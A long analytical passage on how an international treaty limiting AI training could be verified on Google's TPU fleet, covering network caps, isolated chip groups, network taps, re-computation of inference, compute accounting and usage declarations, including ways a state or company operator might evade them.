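Researchers trained two language models across two machines, and traffic between the machines averaged 2–3 gigabytes a second. When they served text with a 70-billion-parameter model, it averaged about 10 kilobytes a second. One low-communication training method cut the total data transferred about a hundredfold, but the remaining exchanges still reached 150–200 megabytes a second, and the researchers' monitor detected them easily.

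Scher and Thiergart had worried that a cap might rule out services that produce images or video. In the experiment, generating one image every two seconds caused traffic peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second. Five-second video clips caused less traffic, because the chips spent longer computing each one. Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose a limit of 1 megabyte a second. All these services stayed below it, and it would keep the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time.

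That number suits their four GPUs better than a real serving fleet. They estimate that 72 GPUs serving R1 would need 1.4 megabytes a second for text alone. Serving images would take more, and images are a large business for Google. Its Nano Banana 2 model had already produced a billion of them by April, according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). A workable limit would have to depend on the size of the group of GPUs and the service it runs.

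But a looser limit gives less protection. If Scher and Thiergart are right about low-communication training, a cap of 1 megabyte a second would make it only about 13 times slower, instead of 100. An operator with enough spare chips and patience might accept that.

### What a network limit would miss

The monitor in the experiment was software running on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". It also covered only the main network connection and the links inside each machine, while a real data centre has other channels, such as management networks. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention a prototype by Amodo that uses a separate network processor to limit the traffic of a single tray of chips. Separate hardware seems necessary if the monitor has to withstand a government, though inspectors would still have to check that nobody had bypassed it.

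Even a network cap that nobody could bypass would be a poor defence against reinforcement learning, because practice answers are text and fit through a connection designed for serving. The chips that write them need new parameters from time to time. A cap would slow that transfer, but the parameters could be sent during the windows for loading models. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave this question to future work, along with training methods that update only a small share of the parameters. Scher and Thiergart have a similar worry about synthetic data, since network limits would not slow down the writing of it.

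A cap also allows training within a group of chips. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft, in about three months. They would need 25 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

Lawful traffic may also be heavier than the experiment suggests. Some serving systems use one group of chips to process a prompt and another to generate the answer, and must pass stored intermediate results between them. The experiment didn't include such systems. It also left out research experiments, which use a lot of computing and may not resemble either production training or serving.

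### Isolating a cube of TPUs

Nobody seems to have published a test of network limits on TPUs, so applying them to Google's fleet means reasoning from descriptions of the hardware. The natural group to isolate is the 64-chip cube, since its internal wiring is fixed. The verifier could ask Google to set the mirrors in the optical switches so that each cube connects only to itself, and then lock them. On TPU v4, each cube has two links to every switch, so this looks physically possible.

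Instead of locking the mirrors, Google could leave them movable and log their positions. A verifier could see from the log how many cubes the switches had joined at any moment, but not what the chips were computing. However, Google's software controls the mirrors and would presumably write the log too. An inspector could check a lock by looking at it, but to trust a log, the verifier would need its own recorder on the switches.

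Neither method would work while the ordinary data-centre network stayed open. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes a network that links over 134,000 of Google's newest training chips and carries up to 47 petabits a second. Divided evenly, that is about 350 gigabits a second for each chip, or 2.8 terabytes a second for 64 chips, which is about ten times the R1 estimate for training. The previous network is at least a quarter as fast as the new one, so Ironwood cubes could probably also train together without the optical switches.

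A limit would therefore have to cover every network connection on a cube's 16 machines. If one device could cover a whole cube, a million chips would need about 15,600 devices, far fewer than the 250,000 probes needed to measure their power.

The size of the group matters for two reasons. A larger group can train a larger model by itself, and it also needs a higher cap, because it serves more users. The training traffic hardly grows, since a group can add up its gradients before sending them. The table below uses 10¹¹ bytes a second for training, 20 kilobytes a second per chip for serving, and Ironwood chips at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed:

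| Isolated group | Traffic for serving text | Training traffic compared with serving | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP alone | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cube (64 chips) | 1.3 MB/s | 80,000 times | 98 days | 27 years |
| Four cubes (256 chips) | 5 MB/s | 20,000 times | 24 days | 7 years |
| One pod (9,216 chips) | 180 MB/s | 540 times | 16 hours | 68 days |
| Large site (100,000 chips) | 2 GB/s | 50 times | 1.5 hours | 6 days |

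Isolated cubes would be a strong defence against a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. They would mainly slow a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take one cube three months instead of the 16 hours a full pod needs. That would leave a realistic chance of detecting the run through power measurements. A cube would still need only ten days to reach 10²³ FLOP, the MIRI draft's ceiling for post-training.

### What large lawful jobs would lose

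Some of Google's ordinary work wouldn't fit inside a cube. The largest initial training jobs for ad models, which now take a couple of days on 256 chips, would take about eight days on one cube. Google could allow four cubes (256 chips) to work together, but that many chips can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a month.

Updating the ad models may be a bigger problem because their lookup tables are large. If a serving cube loaded a fresh 500-gigabyte copy every hour, it would need about 140 megabytes a second, over 100 times the traffic for serving text. Google might reduce this by sending only the rows that had changed. The verifier could also set a loose limit on incoming data and a tight one on outgoing data, since Scher and Thiergart suggest tailoring the two separately. The cube could then load new models but couldn't contribute its gradients to a large run.

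Very large research jobs, bulk inference on large amounts of video, and cloud customers who train their own models within the rules would all need chips with a full-speed network. Google would have to keep part of the fleet without network limits for them, and the verifier would concentrate its other checks on that part.

### Separate chips for training and inference

Google has started to separate its training and inference hardware for commercial reasons. In April 2026 it announced two chips in one generation, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. But the 8i can also train, so inspectors couldn't rule out training just by identifying the chips. Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure writes that "both chips can run various workloads" (Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*), and the product page, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, labels the 8i "optimized for inference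 and reinforcement learning".

Gupta and Mugazambi give the specifications of both chips. The training times below assume that 8-bit arithmetic runs at half the 4-bit speed and that the chips reach 40% of it:

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit speed (operations per second) | 12.6 × 10¹⁵ | 10.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Main memory per chip | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Largest pod | 9,600 chips | 1,152 chips, up to 1,024 of them active |
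| Time for one pod to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | 12 hours | 6 days |
| Time for one pod to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | 48 days | 18 months |

Each 8i chip does 80% as much arithmetic as an 8t. Its main disadvantage for a large training run is its smaller pod, which matters only if the pods work separately. If the data-centre network let 20 pods work together efficiently, they could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month.

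The 8i may be easier to isolate, though. Copper cables join its chips into groups of 32, and optical switches join up to 36 groups into a pod. If the optical links were locked, each group would still have 9.2 terabytes of memory, more than enough for a trillion-parameter model, which takes up 1 terabyte in an 8-bit format. A group would need about six months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Locking the links would probably make the biggest models run less efficiently, because Google built the larger pods for models in which any chip may have to reach any other to process a token. Inspectors would also have to check the physical cabling, because the 8i supports several network layouts, according to ServeTheHome.

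Google has since made the division between the two chips less clear. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that the TPU 8tx, a system Google announced in November for confidential inference, combines the 8t chip with the 8i's network layout. Google Cloud also recommends the 8tx for small-scale training. In November, Google still listed its eighth-generation systems as "coming soon". The TPUs it already offered, Ironwood and the older Trillium, handle both training and inference.

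A chip that could not be used for training would be more useful to a verifier, but Scher and Thiergart think it may be extremely difficult or effectively impossible to make. It would have to withstand a capable government and future training methods designed around its weaknesses. Developing and testing it would take at least two years, and replacing existing chips would take longer. They consider such chips more promising for domestic rules, since companies are generally less capable than states and more likely to obey the law.

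### Separate sites

A treaty could also assign some data centres to serving and others to training, so inspectors could spend most of their time at the training sites. Some separation may happen anyway, because serving sites benefit from being close to users, while training can go wherever there is enough power.

Distance no longer prevents chips from working together. Gupta and Mugazambi write that Google's software can spread a training run across multiple clusters and more than a million TPUs. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, so a verifier might have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

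Limiting the traffic between sites would help less than isolating cubes. A site with 100,000 Ironwood chips could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in six days without any outside connection. Serving would also require a cap so high that ordinary training traffic would be only about 50 times the cap, and low-communication training might close that gap. A limit at the edge of the site makes more sense as a second barrier around cubes that are already isolated. Inspectors could check the cables leaving a site more easily than those between its machines, because there are far fewer of them.

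Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, reports nearly 100 TPU customers, some of whom install the chips in their own data centres. The treaty would have to apply the same limits in those data centres. Otherwise, an operator could keep its own serving chips isolated and train on someone else's chips.

### The cost of giving up a shared fleet

Every form of separation reduces the efficiency the operator gains from sharing chips. Suppose real-time serving needs 80,000 chips in the evening, 40,000 before dawn and 60,000 on average. On a shared fleet, large training jobs can use the chips that serving leaves free. If Google isolates the 80,000 chips, a quarter of their time goes unused unless bulk inference or small jobs can fill it. Much bulk inference on text could probably do so, because it needs little traffic between groups of chips.

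Separation would be expensive even if it wasted only a small share of servers. Alphabet spent $35.7 billion on capital investment in the first quarter of 2026. The overwhelming majority went on technical infrastructure, and about 60% of that, or roughly $21 billion, went on servers. If separation wasted 5% of those servers, Alphabet would lose about $1 billion on one quarter's purchases. Google would also lose sales, since Pichai told investors that cloud revenue would have been higher if the company could have met demand.

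Separating the fleet would also make it harder for Google to adjust to new demand, because it would have to forecast how many chips each side would need. The treaty could let Google move cubes between the sides after giving notice. Scher and Thiergart count this flexibility as both an advantage and a weakness, because a government that left the agreement could also reconnect its chips quickly. Network limits would therefore do little to lengthen the breakout time.

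The loss from separation should shrink as Google buys more specialised chips. Google says the 8i offers up to 80% more performance per dollar than Ironwood for inference, and the 8t up to 2.7 times as much for large-scale training. An operator with both chips therefore already has a reason to do most serving on the 8i and most training on the 8t. The operator also has to compare the loss from separation with the loss from the shutdown that the MIRI draft might otherwise require.

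Isolating only part of the fleet would still help. If the operator isolated 70,000 of its 100,000 H100s, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take up 43% of the other 30,000 chips' time over 90 days, compared with 13% of the whole fleet's time. The verifier could then leave a third of the 30,000 chips' time unexplained and still rule out such a run on them. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take up only 0.43% of their time, so to rule that out, the verifier would still need to account for almost all of it.

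## Can recorded traffic and repeated computation confirm what ran?

Even if the serving chips were isolated, part of the fleet would still be on a fast network, and a verifier would have to check the work done there. It could record those chips' inputs and outputs, then rerun a random sample of the recorded jobs on other machines to see whether the results match. Researchers call this re-computation.

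Yonadav Shavit proposed an early version of this approach for training runs in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). AI chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the parameters they held, and the developer would keep a record of the run. Inspectors would then repeat parts of the run to check that it produced the fingerprinted parameters. They would have to trust that the chips saved accurate fingerprints.

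Newer proposals mostly put the recorder on the network cable, so that a verifier can add it to existing data centres. Baker and colleagues list these network taps among six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) proposes a "digital perimeter" that records the traffic of a whole cluster.

### How a check works

Much of the recent engineering comes from Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, and several co-authors. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, and related papers describe a procedure that goes roughly like this:

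1. The operator declares which models and programs its chips run.
2. A tap copies the traffic on the cable, and a processor turns each piece of data into a hash. This is a short string that serves as a fingerprint. The same data always give the same hash, any change gives a different one, and nobody can work back from the hash to the data.
3. The verifier receives the hashes and the times. The operator keeps the data.
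4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator loads the matching data into an isolated group of machines, which check that the data still give the same hash.
5. Those machines run the declared program on the recorded input and compare the result with the recorded output. The verifier learns only whether they match, or some other fact that both sides agreed to reveal.

The operator has to commit to every record before it knows which ones the verifier will pick. If it invents conversations with Gemini to hide a training run, each invented answer has to be one that the declared model would have written, and the obvious way to get such an answer is to run the model.

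A match shows that the declared program turned this input into this output. The verifier still has to check that the program is allowed, for example by comparing the model's fingerprint with a list of approved models.

Baker and colleagues want the repeat runs done on small clusters that both sides can physically guard. Two rival powers would find it hard to agree on which chips to use, since either might have hidden a flaw in them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem for the tap. A glass splitter divides the light beam carrying the hashes, so the operator gets a copy of everything the verifier receives and can confirm that nothing else is leaving. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* extends the idea to the repeat runs by having each side rely on its own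 processors and compare results with the other.

### Can a tap keep up?

In *Network Traffic Hashing*, the engineering company Amodo Design tested whether ordinary equipment can hash traffic as fast as it arrives. A server with 32 processor cores kept up with a 400-gigabit-per-second link when packets were 1,500 bytes or longer. It fell behind when they were small, because a full link can carry 595 million of the smallest packets a second. The hashing hardware in an Nvidia network processor reached only about 162 gigabits a second.

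Each link would need roughly one such server. A data centre has relatively few links to the outside world, but inside it, Google's newest training network can carry about 350 gigabits a second for each chip, and hashing all of that would take almost one server per chip. Amodo Design plans to try programmable chips, which should take up less space. Limiting traffic to and from serving chips would also help, because a cube that sends and receives only a few megabytes a second needs a much simpler recorder.

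In the research note on taps, Cankaya estimates that recording traffic at the edge of a data centre would add less than 0.01% to its upfront cost. Optical taps inside the data centre would add about 0.2–1.5%, even though they would record only random samples. Applied to the $35.7 billion that Alphabet invested in the first quarter of 2026, these percentages come to less than $4 million at the edge and about $70 million to $540 million inside.

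Nobody has yet built the complete edge device. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second, roughly a ten-thousandth of the speed of Amodo Design's link.

### Why the same question can get different answers

A model often gives different answers to the same question, which complicates comparing the results. This is partly by design, because the software picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. But answers can vary even on a setting that always picks the most likely token, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt on that setting produced 80 different answers.

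The cause is rounding. Imagine a chip that rounds every result to three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

Real chips keep more digits, but they still round, and they add thousands of numbers in parallel. The order of addition, which affects the rounding, depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many users' requests the chip is handling at once. Sometimes a tiny difference in rounding changes which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the answers diverge from there.

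### Allowing for the noise

Karvonen and colleagues accept some noise and measure it. The operator records the starting value of its random number generator so the verifier can repeat the random part of each token choice. The verifier feeds the recorded answer through the model all at once, which often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generating them one by one. At each position, the verifier compares the recorded token with the one it would have picked.

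If the two tokens differ but had nearly equal scores, the cause is probably rounding. A large gap between their scores suggests a different model or different settings. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and checks whether the average falls within the range produced by machines running the declared model and settings.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models with 8 billion to 30 billion parameters, and over 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method could distinguish almost perfectly between the declared model and a copy compressed to 4 bits per parameter. A compressed model needs fewer chips, so the operator of a mixed fleet could cheat by declaring the full model, serving the compressed one, and training on the chips it saved.

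Smaller changes were harder to detect. For the largest of the three models, honest results from two types of GPU varied so much that the method missed a slight change in how randomly the model picked its tokens. It detected the change reliably when the verifier used the same hardware and software setup as the operator.

Any tolerance also gives the operator some freedom to cheat. The operator could hide a message in ordinary answers by choosing between nearly tied tokens. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could escape. At that rate, an operator running 200,000 GPUs at full capacity could smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in less than three days.

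### Reproducing every bit

The tolerance may be unnecessary. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that the rounding is predictable if the operator also records the type of chip, the exact parameters, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and how many requests each step handled. Most of these rarely change, and the request count adds one number per step.

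In Cankaya's tests, repeat runs on identical GPUs with the same settings matched exactly for models including one with 30 billion parameters and the larger GLM-4.6. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates how several Nvidia GPUs round. In one block of a model with 4 billion parameters, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. A verifier could therefore repeat the work without owning the same GPUs. Because the number of requests affects the rounding, a mismatch might also expose undeclared work that the operator ran alongside the declared requests.

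The method has gaps. A few programs add numbers in whatever order they arrive, so their results vary even on identical hardware. Cankaya found this in only a few compressed models. The emulator has also not yet run a mixture-of-experts model, though Cankaya expects that it could. Most frontier models use this design, in which each token uses only some of the parameters.

Training is harder to repeat exactly, because some common software for the backward pass adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. Developers can choose versions with a fixed order, and DeepSeek does. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) tested a more tolerant method, repeating parts of fine-tuning runs on different devices. The resulting parameters were close to the recorded ones, but the differences grew with longer stretches. Recording fingerprints more often keeps the stretches short but slows training.

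### How many jobs to repeat

If a share d of the records is false and the verifier repeats n of them at random, its chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

With d = 1%, each check has a 99% chance of missing. The chance that all 300 miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the verifier has about a 95% chance of finding something. The total number of records hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well on a billion records as on a million.

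On a fleet of 100,000 H100s, an operator might cover for a hidden run by inventing serving records for the chips it used. If the records represent equal amounts of chip time, the verifier would need this many checks over 90 days:

| Size of hidden run | Share of records that are false | Checks for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 13% | 22 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.3% | 230 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.13% | 2,300 |

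For the million chips in Anthropic's deal with Google, the last figure would be about 23,000. That would still take little computation. Cankaya calculates that repeating 3,200 exchanges of 6,000 tokens, with a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, takes 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. About three high-end server processors could do this in a day, or perhaps 30 with the extra work of imitating a GPU.

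The condition that records cover equal chip time is important. Suppose one record out of a million is false, but it covers 13% of the fleet's time. If the verifier gives every record the same chance of selection, 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of finding it. If the verifier selects records in proportion to their chip time, 22 checks have a 95% chance. The verifier therefore needs to know how long each job took, and it can't rely on the operator's word alone.

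Honest records can also fail to match. If one in a thousand did, 2,300 checks would produce about two false alarms, and a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would add only about three real ones. A mismatch could come from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory, and Cankaya's system overview calls the difficulty of telling these apart the attribution problem. If the operator can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, the checks deter it less, but if the verifier treats every bug as a violation, the agreement will collapse. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on how much more the operator must disclose after each unexplained mismatch.

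### Work that leaves no record

The sampling formula applies only to recorded work. If 1,000 H100s train a model for 12 days without sending anything past a tap, every recorded job can still be genuine, and the verifier will not detect the training however many of those jobs it repeats.

Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that a tap at the edge of the data centre does not directly prevent hidden work, though it makes the results hard to get out. The operator couldn't easily copy a new model to another site, and if it served the model to customers, the answers would fail the check. That would remove much of the commercial reward. But a government that planned to leave the agreement could keep the model inside the data centre until it withdrew.

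Taps inside the data centre could detect the training itself, because they would record the gradients passing between groups of chips, but they would miss traffic that stays within a group. On Google's fleet, a tap between cubes could detect several cubes training together. It would miss a single Ironwood cube training alone, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months.

A tap on optical fibre can split off some of the light, although engineers must still confirm that enough reaches the other end. A tap on copper needs active electronics that read and resend the signal. Cankaya expects copper taps to be costly and to need at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could start. Google's TPU 8i uses copper within each group of 32 chips, so taps on those links would face this delay.

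### Do the records account for the whole fleet?

Compute accounting is meant to show how much work remains unconfirmed by subtracting the confirmed work from the total the chips could have done. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating that total with power meters or other sensors.

The computation an operator declares can differ from what its chips performed for innocent reasons. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that declares a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, because they repeated some calculations to save memory. If the verifier accepted such differences without checking, an operator could use the same explanation to hide 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for five runs at the MIRI draft's limit.

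For serving, chip-hours are a better unit than operations because the chips spend much of their time waiting for memory. The verifier could time the jobs it repeats on identical chips and estimate how long all the recorded jobs should have taken. But the operator might know a faster way to run them and use the saved time for unrecorded work. Baker and colleagues list how to estimate a job's best achievable efficiency as an open research problem.

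Fluctuating demand makes it harder to account for all of a fleet's computing time. An operator with 80,000 H100s might need all of them in the evening but only 60,000 on average. That would leave 43 million chip-hours unused over 90 days, enough for about 150 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP or one of 10²⁶. Records of users' requests can't show whether those chips, or any that the operator keeps in reserve, were actually idle.

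The operator could switch idle chips off, and a power meter could confirm that they were off, but the chips would take longer to bring back into use. It could also fill quiet hours with bulk inference, which leaves records. Failing that, idle chips could run "proof of work", a pointless calculation that can't be solved without a known amount of computing. The chips would have to stop the calculation as soon as users returned, and running it would waste electricity.

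*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives three conditions, any one of which would convince its author that checking inference would slow training substantially. The first is a proof of work or memory that accounts for more than 95% of computation. The second is wiping the chips' memory every few minutes. The third is reproducing outputs so precisely that less than 0.01% of their capacity could carry hidden messages. The author knew of no demonstration that met any of these conditions.

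Even accounting for 95% of chip-hours would not be enough to enforce a low limit on training. On 100,000 H100s, the remaining 5% over 90 days would allow almost 40 training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP each, though not a single run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Private searches and secret code

Search queries are among the most sensitive data a company holds, and no operator would hand them to a foreign government. In the system Cankaya's overview describes, the queries never leave the building, even in encrypted form. The verifier gets hashes, and the repeat runs take place in an isolated room at the operator's site.

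The operator would have to keep every recorded query and answer for as long as the verifier might ask for it. Storing text is affordable. At four bytes per token, the 32 billion tokens a minute passing through Google's model APIs would fill about 180 terabytes a day. A user's right to delete personal data is a bigger obstacle, because deleting a record would leave a hash that nobody could check. A dishonest operator could then claim that users had deleted whatever records it didn't want to produce, so the agreement would need to limit how much data could be missing.

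Google's ranking code is also secret, and advertisers and website owners want to know how it works. A machine can run the code and report only whether the results match, but someone or something has to read the code to tell the verifier what it is for. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests letting the verifier's representative examine confidential material in a controlled room and take away only what they can remember. An AI agent might eventually do this job and report only its conclusion. Both governments would then have to trust the agent, which may be no easier than trusting a chip.

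Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the need for such a room, because they let an operator prove mathematically that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the data. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, proving 3,200 answers of 600 tokens each would take one machine about 160 years. Thousands of machines could share the work, but frontier models are much larger.

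### Thousands of models that keep changing

Repeating a job requires the exact version of the model that ran it. This is manageable for a chatbot, because the company may serve the same version for weeks, but Google's ad models can change every hour. Saving a 500-gigabyte ad model hourly for 90 days would take about 1 petabyte, and doing so for 1,000 such models would take more than an exabyte (a million terabytes). Google could save only the table rows that changed, or keep one starting copy and repeat the training to recover later versions. But errors grow with the length of the training being repeated, so Google would still need to save copies frequently.

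The verifier would probably do better to leave most ad models out of re-computation, since they are too small to matter, and have Google run them on isolated cubes. It could then concentrate re-computation on big jobs and a few widely used language models.

Search adds another complication because its answers depend on a constantly changing index of the web. If the tap sat close to the accelerators, it would record the web pages that other machines sent to the model along with the user's question, so the verifier wouldn't have to rebuild the index. Cankaya and colleagues mention one recorder per TPU pod as a possible arrangement, though their reason is to divide up the processing.

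Google can't declare everything on its fleet by itself, because Anthropic and other cloud customers would have to supply their own models and code for the repeat runs. If customers encrypt their traffic, somebody also has to keep the keys. A customer that competes with Google would be unlikely to want Google to run the room where the computation is repeated.

### Reproducing a TPU's results

None of these experiments used TPUs. Cankaya's emulator depends on detailed studies of how Nvidia's chips add numbers, and researchers have done similar work for some of AMD's. A verifier would need similar details about each TPU generation and about Google's compiler, which arranges the calculations differently for different groups of chips. Google could supply this information, and the verifier could test it on its own TPU system.

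The repeat runs could also use real TPUs that the verifier doesn't trust. Cankaya and colleagues suggest controlling everything that enters and leaves such machines, so that they can't receive the expected answer from outside. The verifier then wouldn't need to imitate the chip, but Google would be supplying the machines used to check its own, so I would be cautious about relying on this alone.

### How soon it could be ready

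The parts are at very different stages:

| Part | Tested so far | Main gap on a TPU fleet | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap at the edge of a site | Hashing on a 400-gigabit link, and a slow software simulation of the full device | A complete device that withstands attack | A few months for a small team to build a demonstration |
| Taps inside a site | Splitters and fast hashing hardware are on sale | Copper links and Google's own interconnect | At least a year before copper taps can go into production |
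| Repeating inference | With some tolerance, models of up to 30 billion parameters. Exactly, models of 30 billion and more on identical GPUs, but only 4 billion in emulation | TPU arithmetic and frontier-sized models | Unclear |
| Repeating training | Parts of fine-tuning runs, with small errors | Exact repetition of large runs | Unclear |
| Compute accounting | Mostly designs on paper | Idle chips and repeated calculations | Under a year, according to Scher and Thiergart |

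Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of compute accounting as only "medium" in 2024, and even that now looks optimistic, because nobody seems to have demonstrated the method on a working data centre since. Cankaya's system overview sets design goals of deployment within weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. Baker and colleagues expect that operators will be able to get around taps and sensors until research has made substantial progress.

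A trial on a block of Nvidia GPUs that serves one openly available model could probably start within a year, because most of what it needs already exists. The conference version of *DiFR* presents its method as a check on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Gemini's parameters are secret, so a similar trial of Gemini on TPUs would also need Google's cooperation and a secure room, and might take two or three years. Covering all of Search, advertising and cloud computing would take longer still, because the verifier would have to account for thousands of changing models and for the hours when chips are idle.

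## Could a company's declarations of use be believed?

Secure recorders and repeat runs are probably years away from covering a fleet like Google's. Usage declarations could start much sooner, because the company already keeps most of the records it would need. A rival government would still need to check them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that self-reporting by developers does not replace external oversight. A declaration's value depends on how big a lie could get past the people who check it.

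### Logging and publishing

The most detailed scheme comes from Dean and Larsen, who want AI companies to be able to show that they have moved computing away from making AI more capable. It has six steps:

1. The company logs every job in a database, with its chip-hours, the type of chip, the time, and the person or account responsible. For research jobs it also records the code and data. For inference it records the model, the number of tokens, whether the results feed into training, and usually the text itself.
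2. It converts hours on different chips into one unit, such as hours on an H100.
3. AI systems and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities work, broadly defined, and everything else.
4. The company estimates how much capacity sat idle, including spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use.
5. It publishes the resulting split, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities work.
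6. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with two invented splits, one for a company working at full speed and one for a company that has slowed down:

| Use of computing | Full speed | Slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
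| Programs that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

These categories suit a company that does little except build and sell AI models. Google would also have to fit search, video recommendations and advertising into them. Training an ad model would probably count as "other research", since it doesn't make general-purpose AI more capable. That category would then be large and full of genuine training jobs, which would make it an obvious place to hide a frontier training run.

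A company can also change the share of computing it reports for training by choosing how to convert different chips into one unit. An Ironwood chip does about 17 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per second as a TPU v4, but it reads its memory only about six times as fast. Suppose a company trains on a million TPU v4 chips and serves users on a million Ironwood chips. Training takes 14% of its computing if one Ironwood chip counts as six TPU v4 chips, but 6% if it counts as 17. The company could therefore more than halve the reported share without lying. Dean and Larsen would make it publish its conversion ratios, so an auditor could at least redo the calculation.

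The rules for counting compute can also change how companies behave. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes principles for writing rules that companies can't easily game and that don't discourage responsible risk management. For example, if a limit covered the programs that check for misuse, a company could free up chips for research by monitoring its users less.

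### What an error of 6% would hide

Dean and Larsen judge the basic version of their scheme too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. They think additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even during a slowdown. That figure is an estimate for a system nobody has built, and they write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

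The disclosures report shares of a company's computing, so the natural reading is that a share could be wrong by six percentage points. A company that declared 15%, the cap Dean and Larsen suggest for capabilities research, might then be using 21%. A slowdown could probably still work with an error of that size.

A 6% error would be too large for verifying a ban on large training runs. Google doesn't publish the size of its fleet, so this example assumes 3.8 million TPUs, about what Broadcom would ship in five quarters at the rate Epoch AI estimated for the third quarter of 2026. A 6% error would then amount to 228,000 chips. The earlier example of diversion needed 38,000 Ironwood chips to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 17 days. With 228,000, the operator would need less than three days and could complete five such runs between fortnightly disclosures.

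The figure might instead mean 6% of the declared capabilities share, which would be a much smaller error. If that share were 20%, as in the slowed-down example, the error would be 1.2% of the fleet, or about 46,000 chips. That many chips could still reach 10²⁶ FLOP in two weeks.

What matters is the absolute number of chips, so the same percentage can be harmless at a small company and useless at a large one. The table assumes that all the chips are Ironwood and run at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed:

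| Chips in the fleet | 6% of the fleet | Time for that 6% to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Error that would hide 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days | Error that would hide 10²⁴ FLOP over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 600 | 2.9 years | 70% | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 6,000 | 3.5 months | 7% | 0.07% |
| 1 million | 60,000 | 10 days | 0.7% | 0.007% |
| 3.8 million | 228,000 | under 3 days | 0.18% | 0.002% |

An auditor with a 6% error could barely rule out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within a quarter on 100,000 chips. On 3.8 million chips, the error would have to be more than 30 times smaller. No ordinary financial audit aims for that precision, and the auditor would also have to be sure that the log was complete. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) makes checking for hidden computing an essential part of the audit.

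A declaration alone can't establish that nobody trained a forbidden model on a fleet as large as Google's. But it can help, because it commits the operator to a detailed account that inspectors can test. Without a declaration, the operator could later explain away almost any reading from a power meter. It has fewer excuses if it has already declared that a block of chips was serving Gemini. Kimpson concludes that declarations combined with sensors outside the chip might be a practical way to verify what ran.

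### Testing the account

The random sample of 30 projects already makes it risky to hide a large run. A hidden run that kept 38,000 chips busy for a full two weeks would use 1% of the 3.8 million-chip fleet. Suppose the company disguised it as one project under "other research", which has 11% of the computing in the slowed-down example. If auditors drew 30 projects from that category in proportion to their computing, they would have a 94% chance of drawing the false one.

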